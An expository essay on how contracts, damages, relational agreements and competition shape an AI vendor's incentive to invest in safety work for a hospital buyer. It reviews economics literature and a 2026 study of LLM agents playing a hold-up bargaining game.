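Bargaining then has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the vendor has built the safe system and set a price of 16. If both sides expect the hospital group to accept eventually, the vendor has no reason to lower the price, and the group accepts at once because it would lose by waiting. If both expect the group never to accept, they bargain as though they had no contract, and the vendor gets 11. Both sides can therefore expect the group to accept the price if the vendor made the system safe, and expect to bargain without the contract if it did not. The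 vendor then gets 16 for a safe system and 5 for an unsafe one.

Evans explicitly covers cooperative investment, and a system that remains for sale indefinitely describes most AI better than one that is for sale only once. The weak point is the reliance on the shared understanding. Evans argues that people do let the past affect their bargaining, and cites research in which the terms customers and employees would accept depended on costs already incurred. But his result shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and a hospital group with a new procurement director might settle into an inefficient one.

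### Damages for poor quality

Courts can also award damages when a seller delivers something worse than it promised. In *Breach Remedies Inducing Hybrid Investments*, Göller and Stremitzer (2009) study a contract that names a price and a quality level. If the good falls short, the seller owes expectation damages. They prove that this arrangement gives the seller efficient incentives if the promised quality is high enough, whether or not the parties can renegotiate.

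In the hospital example, suppose the price is 15 and the vendor promises a system worth 22 to the group. The vendor keeps 7 if it spends 8 on the safety work, but only 3 if it delivers the unsafe system and pays 12 in damages. If the vendor promises only a system worth 16, it owes just 6 for delivering the unsafe one. That is less than the 8 it saves, so it skips the work. Göller and Stremitzer likewise find that an intermediate quality level leads to inefficient investment.

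They avoid Hausch and Che's conclusion by assuming that the court can verify both the system's value to the buyer and the seller's production costs. This assumption is reasonable for a tool that transcribes medical notes, since an expert can count the errors and price the time doctors spend correcting them, but it is unreasonable when the concern is a small risk of a fatal recommendation. The vendor must also be able to pay more than 8 in damages, which a liability cap of one year's fees may prevent.

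A contract that doesn't specify quality can also discourage investment. Yeon-Koo Che and Tai-Yeong Chung argued in 1999 that expectation damages lead to no cooperative investment at all. According to Göller and Stremitzer, this was because their contract did not specify quality, whereas a court would normally require a good to at least serve its ordinary purpose. Warranty disclaimers like those common in AI providers' consumer terms may remove that default requirement and bring back the problem Che and Chung described.

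Che and Chung preferred reliance damages, under which a buyer that refuses the good refunds what the seller spent on the investment. The court then has to verify only the spending. Suppose the price is 15 and the parties split the difference in any renegotiation. If the system is safe, the hospital group gets 7 by accepting it. If it refused, it would pay 8 in damages and get 11 from renegotiating, leaving 3, so it accepts. If the system is unsafe, the group refuses it, has nothing to refund, and gets 5 from renegotiating. The vendor keeps 7 if it does the safety work and 5 if it doesn't, so it does the work.

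This works less well if the hospital group can set the price after refusing. The group would refund the 8, offer next to nothing for the safe system and keep about 14. The vendor would recover its costs but gain almost nothing by investing. As with cost-plus pricing, a verified bill is also poor evidence that the vendor tested carefully.

Göller and Stremitzer add that reliance damages can lead the seller to overinvest at every price if the investment also cuts the seller's own costs. Some safety work does this. For example, an automated test suite that catches dangerous answers may also save the vendor a lot of customer support. Damages for poor quality avoid that problem, so they are the better choice where a court can measure failures, but neither remedy helps much with rare disasters.

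### A contract price that people feel bound by

Hausch and Che assume that a buyer will use its power to lower the price. In the laboratory, many people behave as though they do not expect this. Hoppe and Schmitz let sellers spend 8 euros to raise a good's value to the buyer from 10 to 22, the figures used in the hospital example. Each pair played once. The buyer could see whether the seller had invested, but the price could not depend on it directly. The table shows the results for four of their treatments and counts every pair, including those in which someone declined to take part or sign.

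| Agreement before the investment | What happened afterwards | Prediction for selfish players | Pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offered any price | No investment | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | The sale went ahead at 15 | No investment | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Binding option | The buyer could buy at 15 or not at all | Investment | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
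| Renegotiable option | The buyer could buy at 15 or offer another price | No investment | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

Sellers often invested even with no contract, although a selfish buyer would then have offered them almost nothing. Fairness could explain that, but it does not easily explain why the renegotiable option raised investment by 26 percentage points. The buyer can choose any price once the seller has invested, with or without that option. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that standard models of fairness, in which people care about how much the other side earns, therefore predict the same investment in both cases.

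Their tentative explanation is that the contract is a reference point, which sets what each side feels entitled to. A seller who has signed an option at 15 and then receives an offer of 9 sees a cut of 6. Without a contract, the same seller might see 9 as a disappointing but legitimate opening offer. If buyers also feel that the seller is due 15, or fear that an angry seller will refuse a lower offer, they have a reason to pay 15 rather than try to pay less.

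Later experiments support part of this explanation. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, found that an initial contract strongly affected renegotiation, beyond its effect on what each side could get if the talks failed. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that contracts still acted as reference points when people could make informal agreements and revise the terms later.

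The option price of 15 may also have mattered because it pointed both players to an equal split, in which a seller who has spent 8 keeps 7 and the buyer also keeps 7. Hoppe and Schmitz did not run a treatment in which players were only told that 15 was a usual price, so their four treatments cannot separate the effect of signing a contract from the effect of naming a fair price.

A contract price could therefore be worth something to an AI vendor even if the buyer can get out of it. Relying on this would be unwise, since about a third of the pairs with the renegotiable option still ended without the investment.

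### AI agents in the same game

Companies may soon leave some purchasing to AI agents, which might not share people's sense of what a contract entitles them to. In October 2026, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* reported on a version of Hoppe and Schmitz's game played by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers explained all the rules and payoffs to each agent and told it to maximise its own side's profit.

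The study used Hoppe and Schmitz's four contract types and added a comparison theirs lacked, a game without a contract in which the agents were told that $15,000 was a commonly quoted price. Each game was based on a story from one of 32 kinds of business. In one story, a supplier could adapt a seawater treatment unit to the tanks of a particular aquarium. The adaptation cost $8,000, raised the unit's value to the aquarium from $10,000 to $22,000 and was useless to anyone else. In half of the stories, these amounts were tripled. With 96 stories, five contract types (counting no contract as one) and three pairings of the models, the main study had 1,440 games.

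The agents invested only when theory predicted they would. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a quoted price or a renegotiable option. In the 288 games with a fixed price, every buyer refused to sign because it expected to pay $15,000 for an unadapted unit worth $10,000. One seller facing the renegotiable option explained that the buyer would do best to decline the option and offer about zero whether or not the seller adapted the unit.

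No seller invested under the renegotiable option, so those games could not show whether buyers would have been as harsh as the sellers expected. The researchers asked buyer agents separately what they would do with an adapted unit. No buyer used the renegotiable option, and none offered more than $1,000, even for units worth $22,000 or $66,000. The sellers' pessimism was justified, because if they had invested and accepted these offers, they would have lost nearly the whole cost of the adaptation.

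The order to maximise profit could have explained the agents' choices, so the researchers ran another 1,152 games comparing the original instructions with a version that left out that order. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, since the question itself could have prompted the calculation. Investment stayed at 100% with the binding option, and at zero with the renegotiable option and with no contract. But the rules still described the game entirely in terms of money, so an agent that a hospital group had told to treat suppliers fairly might behave differently.

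The agents might also have recognised a textbook problem and recalled its answer, so the researchers tested this by changing the numbers in a further 384 games. In some, the option price was so low that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted unit. For example, if the option price is 10 and an unadapted unit is worth 14, the seller is sure of a sale and would waste money by adapting the unit. All 48 sellers in this position declined to adapt, so they were not following a simple rule such as investing whenever the option price covers the cost.

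A second change, in which adapting the unit would win the sale but lose money, gave weaker evidence. The agents often refused to sign because neither side could gain from such a contract. Only nine games reached the investment decision. Claude Opus 5.5 was the seller in all nine and never invested.

The researchers also tested what happens when the investor can set the price. In this test, the buyer made the investment and faced an automatic pricing program. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the most profitable investment in all 768 decisions, which meant investing nothing when the program set the price. Two smaller models did worse when they could set the price. Given only the rules, GPT-5.6 Luna earned on average about $89,000 less than the best possible profit, which averaged $137,000, and Claude Haiku 5.5 earned about $32,000 less. Contract theory may therefore predict the behaviour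 of strong models better than that of the cheaper ones a company might use for routine purchasing.

The models behaved very differently from Hoppe and Schmitz's human participants, but those participants also had their own money at stake and used a different interface. The number of games also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 96 stories show that the results do not depend on a particular wording, but only two models played the main games, and GPT-6.1 Sol took part in all of them.

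For a company whose agent will invest before a sale, the researchers recommend an option that rules out renegotiation. They recommend a price above both the cost of the investment and the value of the unimproved product, but below the value of the improved one. Ruling out renegotiation would be difficult in practice. The rules of the experiment prevented it, but two companies would have to stop themselves from making a new deal that both wanted.

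### When other buyers want the system

In both experiments, the seller had no other buyer. There were no outside offers to tie a price to, and a seller that rejected an insultingly low offer would have got nothing. The games therefore do not test whether a buyer matches a rival's offer, or whether a seller will invest when the market covers most of its cost and a contract covers the rest.

Suppose the clinics offer 10 for the safe system, and the contract gives the hospital group an option to buy it at 12. A group that behaves like the AI buyers will let the option lapse and offer 10, and the vendor will accept. The safety work then raises the vendor's revenue by only 6. To secure the premium, the contract has to oblige the group to pay the extra 2, with damages of at least 2 if it refuses.

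With such an obligation, an outside-option contract avoids the problem that Hausch and Che described. The court does not need the parties to report honestly on the safety work, because the clinics' offer is separate evidence. The contract can therefore set different terms for safe and unsafe systems without relying on a threat to waste anything. The agreed terms already lead to a sale, so the parties have nothing to gain jointly by changing them. This holds only if the offer is genuine and reflects the safety work.

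Evidence from human subjects gives some reason to expect outside options to have a weaker effect than theory predicts. According to the AI agents paper, a 2004 experiment by Randolph Sloof and colleagues tested outside options held by the side that does not invest. In theory, such an option removes the hold-up problem when it is valuable enough to determine the price, but in the laboratory investment still fell short of the efficient level. When the option was too poor to affect the price, hold-up was less of a problem than theory predicted. The seller's own outside option, which is the one that matters for an outside-option contract, remains untested in this kind of game.

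The one-shot design also excludes any damage to the buyer's reputation. An aquarium that paid $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 would struggle to find a supplier willing to adapt the next one.

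## Repeated purchases as a substitute for courts

A hospital group that needs a new release of its system every year has to keep buying from the same vendor. If the group breaks its promise to the vendor this year, the vendor can skip the safety work next year.

A relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep because they would lose future business by breaking it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, point out that such an agreement can depend on outcomes that only the two parties observe. It therefore suits safety work that the buyer can observe but a court cannot verify. But no court will enforce the agreement, so it lasts only as long as neither side would gain by breaking it.

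### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose that every yearly release needs its own safety work, with the same costs and values as before, and that the hospital group can set the price. The vendor has done the work, the clinics would pay 10, and the group has informally promised 12. If the group pays only 10, it saves 2, but the vendor stops doing safety work. From the next year on, the group buys an unsafe system for 4 and keeps 6 a year, which is 4 less than the 10 it could have kept each year by honouring its promise.

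Later losses count for less than immediate savings. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of 1 due next year, and it allows for both interest and the chance that there will be no next purchase. With interest at 5% and a 60% chance of renewal, δ is about 0.57. Losing 4 in every later year is equivalent to losing this much today:

4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ)

The hospital group keeps its promise if

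premium ≤ yearly loss × δ / (1 − δ)

*Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* (Itoh and Morita, 2006) derives this condition for a seller that decides every period whether to invest. A premium of 2 requires a δ of at least 1/3. If nobody else wanted the system, the premium would have to be 8 while the yearly loss stayed at 4, so δ would have to be at least 2/3. A 60% chance of renewal is therefore enough for the smaller premium but not for the larger one.

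Weak courts can help too. If the hospital group owed damages of 1 for withholding the premium of 2, only the remaining 1 would depend on future business, and a δ of 1/5 would be enough.

Giving the vendor a share of the gains does not make the promise easier to keep. Suppose δ is 1/3 and the hospital group pays the vendor an extra 1 every year in advance. If the vendor skips the work, it loses future payments worth 0.5 today, so the premium needed to motivate it falls by 0.5, to 1.5. But the group now gains only 3 a year from the relationship instead of 4, so the amount it loses by breaking its promise also falls by 0.5, to 1.5. Baker and colleagues therefore compare the total that both sides could gain by cheating with the total value of the relationship to them.

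Both sides would still gain from safety work after a broken promise, so the vendor's threat to end cooperation may not seem credible. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* (Itoh and Morita, 2011) addresses this problem with a 2003 result by Jonathan Levin. The parties can keep cooperating on terms that leave whoever broke the promise no better off than if cooperation had ended. For example, the vendor could demand 6 in advance and 10 on delivery, leaving the hospital group only 6 a year. Levin also showed that the parties lose nothing by using the same terms every period, so a relational contract can be simple.

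### What the vendor can fall back on

In Baker and colleagues' model, a supplier makes a good that its customer values and that also has another use. A customer that owns the good can break its promise, keep the good and pay nothing, but if the supplier owns it, a customer that breaks its promise must still buy the good for at least what the supplier could get elsewhere.

A vendor is in a stronger position if it runs the model itself and sells access than if the contract makes the system the hospital group's property as the vendor builds it. Under that contract, the clinics' offer of 10 no longer protects the vendor, and the group would save the full 8 by refusing to reimburse the safety work. The required δ therefore rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

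Swings in the market also make informal promises harder to keep. Suppose the clinics' offers for both versions of the system are 3 higher or 3 lower than usual, and the parties learn this only after the vendor has done the work. When offers are low, the hospital group could pay 7 instead of the promised 12 and save 5. When they are high, the vendor could demand 13 and gain 1. These two gains from breaking the promise total 6, so δ has to be at least 0.6. A promise to pay 2 more than the clinics offer lowers the required δ back to 1/3, although the vendor's income then rises and falls with the market. Linking the price to outside offers can therefore be useful even when no court will enforce the link.

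Baker and colleagues use price swings to explain why companies buy their suppliers. Once the customer owns the good, the market price no longer gives either side a reason to cheat.

### When good alternatives do harm

Outside buyers reduce the premium, but they can also reduce what the hospital group loses by breaking its promise. In the main example, the clinics cut the premium from 8 to 2, but the yearly loss stays at 4 because the vendor still does no safety work without the promise.

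The result changes if outside buyers want some safety but not as much as the hospital group. Suppose the vendor can choose between thorough work, which costs 8 and adds 12 to the system's value as before, and basic work, which costs 3 and adds 6. At first the clinics pay 4 for any version. The hospital group can then get thorough work by promising a premium of 8, if δ is at least 2/3.

Suppose the clinics start paying 8 for any system that has at least the basic work. The vendor will then do the basic work without any promise from the hospital group, and keep 5. To get thorough work, the hospital group has to pay 13, which is 5 more than the clinics would. It then keeps 9 a year, compared with 8 if it breaks its promise and settles for basic work. Because breaking the promise loses it only 1 a year, δ must be at least 5/6 for the promise to be credible. If δ is 0.75, the vendor does only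 the basic work, and the system is less safe than it was before the clinics started paying for safety.

Baker and colleagues prove a related result, that a mediocre market can prevent a better arrangement inside a company because both sides know they could fall back on the market if either broke a promise.

Outside buyers help if they reduce the premium by a larger proportion than the yearly loss. They help most when they pay for the same extra safety that the hospital group wants, and do harm when they mainly reward work that the vendor will then do anyway. The two reductions can also cancel out. In the earlier example where the vendor chose how much to spend and the efficient amount was 9, the clinics' interest in safety cuts both the premium and the yearly loss from 9 to 2.25, so the required δ stays at 1/2.

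Better alternatives for the buyer more clearly weaken the promise. A rival vendor that would sell the hospital group a safe system reduces the group's yearly loss without necessarily reducing the premium. The group may also keep that alternative secret. When δ is 1/2, a group that would lose 4 a year will pay a premium of up to 4, but one that would lose only 1 will pay no more than 1. The second group would like the vendor to believe it would lose 4. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) finds that a party that has this kind of private information and sets the terms wants to understate its alternatives, so that its promises motivate the other side, and then break those promises. If the other side sets the terms, the informed party wants to exaggerate its alternatives to get a better deal.

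### Adding a formal price

Hausch and Che's pessimistic result about contracts for cooperative investment applies to a single sale. Itoh and Morita show that repeated sales can change this result. A fixed price alone gives the vendor no reason to invest, but it can make an informal promise easier to keep.

This happens when the investment makes the product less valuable to others. Itoh and Morita mention pens printed with a company's logo, which the seller would have to remove before selling them to anyone else. In the hospital example, the restriction on questions about lethal doses lowers other buyers' offers from 4 to 2. With no formal contract, the hospital group has to promise 12 to cover the cost of 8 and the 4 the vendor could have earned without the restriction. Once the vendor has restricted the model, the group could break its promise, pay 2 and save 10. If a contract fixes the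 price at 4 and the group informally promises a bonus of 8, it can save only 8 by breaking its word.

The formal price does harm for general safety, because a court would make the vendor deliver the safe system for 4, and the vendor could not then use the clinics' offer of 10. The table shows how much the hospital group could save by breaking its promise, and the lowest δ at which the group would keep it.

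| Kind of safety work | Other buyers' offers, before and after | Informal promise only | Formal price of 4 plus an informal bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4, then 10 | 2 (δ of 1/3) | 8 (δ of 2/3) |
| Specific | 4, then 4 | 8 (δ of 2/3) | 8 (δ of 2/3) |
| Restrictive | 4, then 2 | 10 (δ of 5/7) | 8 (δ of 2/3) |

The harm to general safety arises only if the contract binds the vendor. Under a fixed price of the kind MacLeod and Malcomson studied, the vendor could sell to the clinics instead, and their offer would still protect it.

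The benefit to restrictive work is small and exists only when the buyer has nearly all the bargaining power. The restrictions also make the system worth 12 more to the hospital group, so a vendor that gets more than one-seventh of whatever the two sides bargain over would be paid more for the restricted system than for the unrestricted one, even without a promise. A formal price would then remove that extra pay instead of preventing a penalty.

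More elaborate contracts add little. Itoh and Morita (2006) find that an option to buy at a set price does no better than having no formal contract, because the buyer is still tempted to let the option lapse and bargain for a lower price. Itoh and Morita (2011) reach a similar conclusion about contracts that depend on the parties' reports. If investment always moves the bargained price in the same direction, the parties need to consider only a fixed-price contract or no formal contract.

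Real companies use both approaches. According to Itoh and Morita, Japanese carmakers do not use formal prices to motivate their suppliers' investments. They rate suppliers on quality, design and cost, and reward good ratings with better assignments later. In a 2002 study of companies that outsourced information services, Poppo and Zenger found that closer informal relationships went with more complex formal contracts. Information services are closer to AI than carmaking is, but this correlation may exist only because important deals get more of both.

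### Evidence from Kenyan roses

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) estimates what future business was worth in a trade where courts are of little use. Kenyan growers can sell their roses at the Dutch auctions, which certify quality and enforce payment, or directly to foreign buyers, mostly wholesalers. In a direct sale, the buyer can refuse to pay and say the roses arrived in poor condition, and the grower can say they were fine. Of 74 growers interviewed in 2008, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality and delivery schedules.

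The auctions give each grower an outside option with a known price. Direct prices stay fairly constant through the season, while auction prices rise sharply around Valentine's Day. A grower could then earn more by sending the promised roses to auction, and a buyer could take delivery and refuse to pay. Their possible gains from cheating add up to the auction value of that week's roses. If neither cheats, their future business must be worth at least that much.

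The researchers applied this reasoning to customs records. Their main sample covered 189 direct relationships between 56 growers and 71 buyers. The average relationship was worth at least 3.84 times its average weekly revenue.

They also tested whether the parties were trading as much as their promises could support. If so, a 1% rise in the auction price should reduce the quantity traded in the week when cheating is most tempting by 1%, since a larger order would make cheating worthwhile. The estimated reduction was 0.94%, which fits the theory well, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2% and 1.7%.

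If the promises were only just worth keeping, 3.84 weeks of revenue is the relationship's full value rather than a minimum. In the hospital example, the premium of 2 on a yearly price of 12 is nearly nine weeks of revenue, so a relationship only as valuable as the average one in the rose trade would not support that premium.

Relationships that had lasted longer were worth more. The simple theory does not predict this, and Macchiavello and Morjaria's explanation is that buyers gradually learn which growers are reliable. Ethnic violence after Kenya's disputed December 2007 election let them test this explanation. Growers in the affected regions were missing half their workers on average and had to choose which buyers to supply. Deliveries fell least in relationships of intermediate age. New relationships were not yet worth much effort, while buyers in the oldest ones already trusted the grower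 and would not take a missed delivery as a sign of unreliability.

*Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, a later study of the same violence by Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria, found that exporters with direct relationships lost less production and fewer workers. Sales returned to their previous volumes the next season, according to an American Economic Association summary.

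With roses, as with AI services, a buyer may know that the product is poor without being able to prove it. But a rose wholesaler finds out on delivery, whereas a hospital group may use a carelessly tested system for years before anything goes wrong. Suppose neither the group nor the clinics can see the safety work, so the vendor saves the full 8 by skipping it. Even if δ is 0.9 and the vendor keeps the relationship's whole gain of 4 a year, its future business is worth only 36. To deter this, the group would need at least a 22% chance of discovering the omission before the next purchase. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, that might require heavy testing.

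AI vendors also have nothing like the Dutch auctions, where a grower can sell at short notice to buyers who trust the grading. The rose study is good evidence that future business can replace courts when both sides quickly see a broken promise, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for safety work that buyers can't see.

### New releases and renewals

Frequent releases give the hospital group more reason to keep its promises, because the vendor can respond sooner to a broken one. Suppose that money due a year later is worth 80% as much, after allowing for interest and the risk that the group leaves. With a release every year, δ is 0.8 and the group would keep even a promise to pay a premium of 8. With a release every two years, δ is 0.64, which is too low for the group to keep that promise. It would still pay a premium of 2 if releases were less than five years apart. This assumes that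 each release needs the same safety work and brings the same benefit, however long it stays in use.

Releases may also inherit safeguards from earlier ones. If the next release would still be safe without new work, the hospital group would lose nothing until the release after that. For a premium of 2, this raises the required δ from 1/3 to 1/2. Longer-lasting safety work is therefore harder to reward with a promise of future business.

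Monthly billing does little to stop a hospital group from breaking its promise to pay the premium. Once the vendor has finished the work on this year's release, a group that stops paying in January saves the whole year's premium, whether it is billed yearly or monthly. A right to cancel matters more, because it can make renewal less likely. If the chance of renewal falls from 60% to 30%, δ drops to about 0.29, and the group would not keep even a promise of 2.

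A known end date is worse than an uncertain one. If the hospital group has decided to replace the vendor after next year's release, it has no reason to pay next year's premium. A vendor that knows this will not do next year's safety work, so the group loses nothing by withholding this year's premium either. If both sides had known the end date from the start, the same reasoning would have applied to every earlier year, and the vendor would never have relied on the promise.

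## Competing suppliers

A hospital group can replace its vendor only if another vendor has a product to sell. So far, most of the competition in the example has come from the clinics, which also want to buy. More buyers improve the vendor's outside option, so the hospital group has to pay more. Competing suppliers give the group an alternative, and they can also sell to the clinics, which may lower the price the vendor could get elsewhere.

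Competition can lower prices without leading vendors to do less safety work. A vendor does the work if it earns enough more for a safe system than for an unsafe one, and a rival can cut the vendor's income without reducing that difference.

### A rival for the sale

This example leaves out the clinics for now and assumes that a rival offers the hospital group a free, unsafe system worth 10. If vendors name their prices, the vendor can charge 12 for a safe system, which leaves the group with the same 10 it would get from the rival's system. The vendor can't charge anything for an unsafe one. The safety work brings in 12 and costs 8, so the vendor does it and keeps 4.

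Without the rival, the same vendor would have charged 22 for the safe system and 10 for the unsafe one, which is also a difference of 12. Competition from the rival lowers the vendor's price by 10 in both cases, so the reward for safety is unchanged.

The rival can increase the vendor's reward for safety work. Under the deal-me-out rule with equal shares, the hospital group gets half the system's value or the 10 it could get from the rival, whichever is larger. The vendor then gets 11 for a safe system and nothing for an unsafe one. Without the rival, it would have got 11 for a safe system and 5 for an unsafe one, and would have skipped the work. But if the two sides split the difference, the vendor gains only 6 from the work, and if the group sets the price, the vendor gains nothing.

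If the rival's system is equally safe, however, each vendor undercuts the other until the price reaches zero, and each loses the 8 it spent. A vendor that expects its rival to do the safety work should therefore skip it.

The best outcome for everyone together is for exactly one vendor to do the work, but the two vendors may have no way to agree on which. If neither knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each does the work a third of the time. A vendor that does the work then has a two-thirds chance of being the only safe one, and two-thirds of 12 just covers the cost of 8. Both vendors do the work 11% of the time, and neither does it, which is the worst outcome, 44% of the time. With three vendors, the chance that nobody does the work rises to 54%, and it approaches 67% as the number of vendors grows.

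### What a rival does to the contract

When the clinics are again potential buyers, they would pay 4 for the vendor's unsafe system and 10 for its safe one. The outside-option contract sets a price of about 12, which is the clinics' 10 plus a premium of 2. If the hospital group can get the rival's unsafe system free, this is the most it will agree to pay, because at that price it gains 10 with or without the contract.

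If the rival's free system is worth 13 to the group, the group will pay the vendor at most 9, so the vendor would rather sell to the clinics for 10. If the vendor foresees this, it will skip the safety work, because after costs it would make 2 from selling the clinics a safe system and 4 from selling them an unsafe one.

Losing the contract does no harm in this case. The rival's system is worth 13 to the group and the vendor's unsafe system is worth 4 to the clinics, for a total of 17. A safe system for the group would have produced only 14 after costs. The vendor needs 12 to do the work, because it spends 8 and gives up 4 from the clinics, and the group will pay at most 22 minus what the rival's system is worth to it. The contract therefore fails exactly when the work stops being worthwhile. This assumes that the rival's price reflects its costs. A rival that gives its system away for a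 year to win customers could end a contract worth keeping.

A rival that appears after the vendor has done the work creates a different problem, because the group may switch and the vendor then loses its premium. If the group can leave without penalty and the chance of such a rival is 25%, the premium has to be about 2.7 to make up for that risk. The group will not agree to pay that much if it already has a free alternative worth 10.

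The contract can solve this by making the group pay the premium of 2 even if it buys elsewhere. The vendor then gets 12 either way; if the group leaves, 10 of that comes from the clinics. The group will leave only for a system worth more than 12 to it, which is also when separating makes the two parties better off in total.

Rivals can also sell to the clinics. If a free unsafe system lowers the clinics' offers for both versions equally, a premium of 2 is still enough, as long as the contract also lowers the offer that triggers the premium.

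The contract has to provide much more of the vendor's incentive if the clinics can get a free system that is safe enough for them, even though the hospital group would value that system at only 10. The clinics then offer the vendor nothing for either version of its own system. As with specific safety work, the contract has to give the vendor enough incentive to bear the full cost of 8, and the clinics' offers no longer show whether the vendor did the work.

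### When competition cures hold-up

*Does Competition Solve the Hold-up Problem?* (Felli and Roberts, 2015) studies a market where buyers and sellers all invest before they trade, and buyers then bid for sellers. In procurement, vendors usually bid for the buyer by offering low prices, so applying the model there requires swapping the roles.

When vendors compete for buyers, the winning vendor only has to offer the buyer a slightly better deal than the runner-up does. If the winner improves its system, the runner-up's offer doesn't change, so the winner keeps the full value of the improvement. It therefore invests efficiently, given the buyer it ends up serving and what everyone else has done.

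In the earlier example, spending s on safety makes the system worth 10 + 6√s to the hospital group, and the efficient amount is 9. If the group could instead use a free system worth 10, the vendor can charge 6√s. Its profit is then highest when it spends 9, so it needs no contract to spend the efficient amount. A better free rival would not change the best amount to spend when competing, but it could make competing unprofitable. If the rival's system were worth 22, the vendor could charge only 6 after spending 9, so it would do better to spend nothing.

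The buyer, by contrast, invests too little. Suppose the hospital group could spend 3 on tidying its patient records, which would add 5 to the value of the vendor's safe system but only 2 to the value of the rival's unsafe one. The vendor could then raise its price by 3, from 12 to 15. The group would gain 2 from work that costs it 3, so it would leave the records as they are.

Felli and Roberts assume that there are more bidders than partners, that each can trade with only one partner, and that better partners make each other more productive. They also assume that bids are simple prices and that the partners choose among them in order of their own ability, which makes competition strongest. In other orders, bidding is less intense and the side receiving the bids invests even less. If both sides could make bids, both might underinvest. The result is therefore less reassuring for a vendor whose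 customer invites bids and then bargains over the winning one.

The total loss is also hard to estimate. In their 2002 version, Felli and Roberts described it as small when competition is strongest. The later paper finds that it can be large because underinvestment can spread. With the roles of buyer and seller swapped, a vendor that expects to win no customer does not invest. The least attractive buyer invests as though it would trade with that vendor, which may mean not investing at all. The vendor that serves this buyer then has little reason to invest. That vendor is the runner-up for the next buyer, so the process can repeat until nobody invests.

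Competition can also match vendors with the wrong customers. A slightly less able vendor may invest heavily to win the best customer, and the more able vendor may find outbidding it too expensive. Each has then invested the right amount for the customer it serves, but the two should have swapped customers. This cannot happen when the vendors' abilities differ enough.

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (2000), in *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in a Finite Economy*, require only that no buyer and seller could both do better by leaving their partners for each other, and do not specify how the parties bid. Each side can capture the full gain from its investment if both sides of the market have enough close substitutes, a condition they call double overlap. Every pairing of a buyer's quality with a seller's quality must occur at least twice, and neighbouring pairs must have the same quality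 of buyer or the same quality of seller.

In one example, nine buyers each trade with one of nine sellers, and the value of each trade is the buyer's quality multiplied by the seller's. One buyer raises its quality from 2 to 5 and moves to a better seller, which forces several others to change partners. The total value of the trades rises by 9, from 100 to 109. The buyer's share also rises by 9, from 2 to 11, and nobody else's share changes. Other traders with the same qualities determine what each partner can demand, so no partner can claim part of the gain.

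A market with only two buyers and two sellers lacks this protection. Suppose the buyers have qualities of 2 and 3, and one seller raises its quality from 2 to 3 to match the other seller. This raises the total value by 2. If every pair divides its value equally, the seller gains only 1, so it may invest too little. Under another division that respects everyone's alternatives, the seller gains 2.5 because its buyer's share falls, so it may invest too much.

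Hold-up depends less on the number of traders than on how similar they are after investing. Cole and colleagues argue that it can persist even in a large market, because a seller may have made an investment that nobody else has matched. An AI vendor with an unusual safety method could be in this position even with dozens of competitors.

Whether safe vendors can recover their costs also depends on how many customers each can serve. Suppose three hospital groups each want a system, but only two vendors have safe ones and each can serve only one group. The third group has to use the free unsafe system, which gives it a payoff of 10. It would pay up to 12 for a safe one, so both safe vendors can charge 12 and recover their costs. If each vendor could serve all three groups, they would undercut each other until the price fell to zero. This is a serious concern for AI because a vendor can often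 serve another customer with the same model.

Even close competition among both buyers and suppliers does not guarantee that anyone invests. If a trade's value is the buyer's quality multiplied by the supplier's, nobody gains by being the first to raise quality above zero. *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in Large Economies* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 2000) shows that efficient investment is always an equilibrium when there are so many traders that no single one affects the others. But one of the paper's examples also has two inefficient equilibria, one in which some pairs invest too little and one in which some invest too much.

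In these bad equilibria, no trader can gain by changing only its own investment. For example, vendors might not build models that flag uncertain answers because hospitals have no staff to review the flags, and hospitals might not hire reviewers because no model produces flags. Greater variety among traders can eliminate such equilibria. In Cole and colleagues' example, the equilibrium with too little investment disappears if some traders can produce quality at a low enough cost.

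### Investing before an auction

Large buyers often choose a vendor by auction, so a bidder may do the safety work and still lose the sale. If the work costs 8 and earns the winner an extra 12, a vendor can expect to recover its cost only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of winning.

According to *Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Tan (1992) and Piccione and Tan (1996) studied how auction rules affect the research and development that firms do before bidding. That research was meant to reduce costs rather than raise quality. Another line of work, starting with Yeon-Koo Che (1993), studies auctions in which firms bid on both price and quality but the winner does the work afterward, so losing bidders don't waste money on it. A hospital group could use such an auction for tests against its own drug list, but not for a model's basic safety training, which the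 vendor has to do before it has anything to sell.

Bu and colleagues study auctions in which bidders pay for quality in advance. Their main example is a website that sells advertising space and wants good advertisements. Each advertiser privately knows how much it values the space and chooses between a cheap and an expensive design before bidding. The website cannot see the choice but can measure the winning advertisement's quality after showing it. It promises the winner a reward for each unit of quality.

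In equilibrium, only advertisers that value the space highly enough choose the expensive design. For an advertiser exactly at the cutoff,

chance of winning × (own benefit from quality + reward) = extra cost

With more competitors, an advertiser needs a higher value to have the same chance of winning, so a smaller share of bidders invest.

Bu and colleagues' main result is that as the number of bidders grows, the best reward approaches the seller's full marginal benefit from quality. If another unit of quality is worth 3 to the website selling the space, the website should pay the winner about 3 for it. Bidders who expect the reward bid more for the space, so competition returns much of the money to the website. In procurement, which Bu and colleagues describe as structurally identical, a vendor that expects a safety bonus would ask for a lower price.

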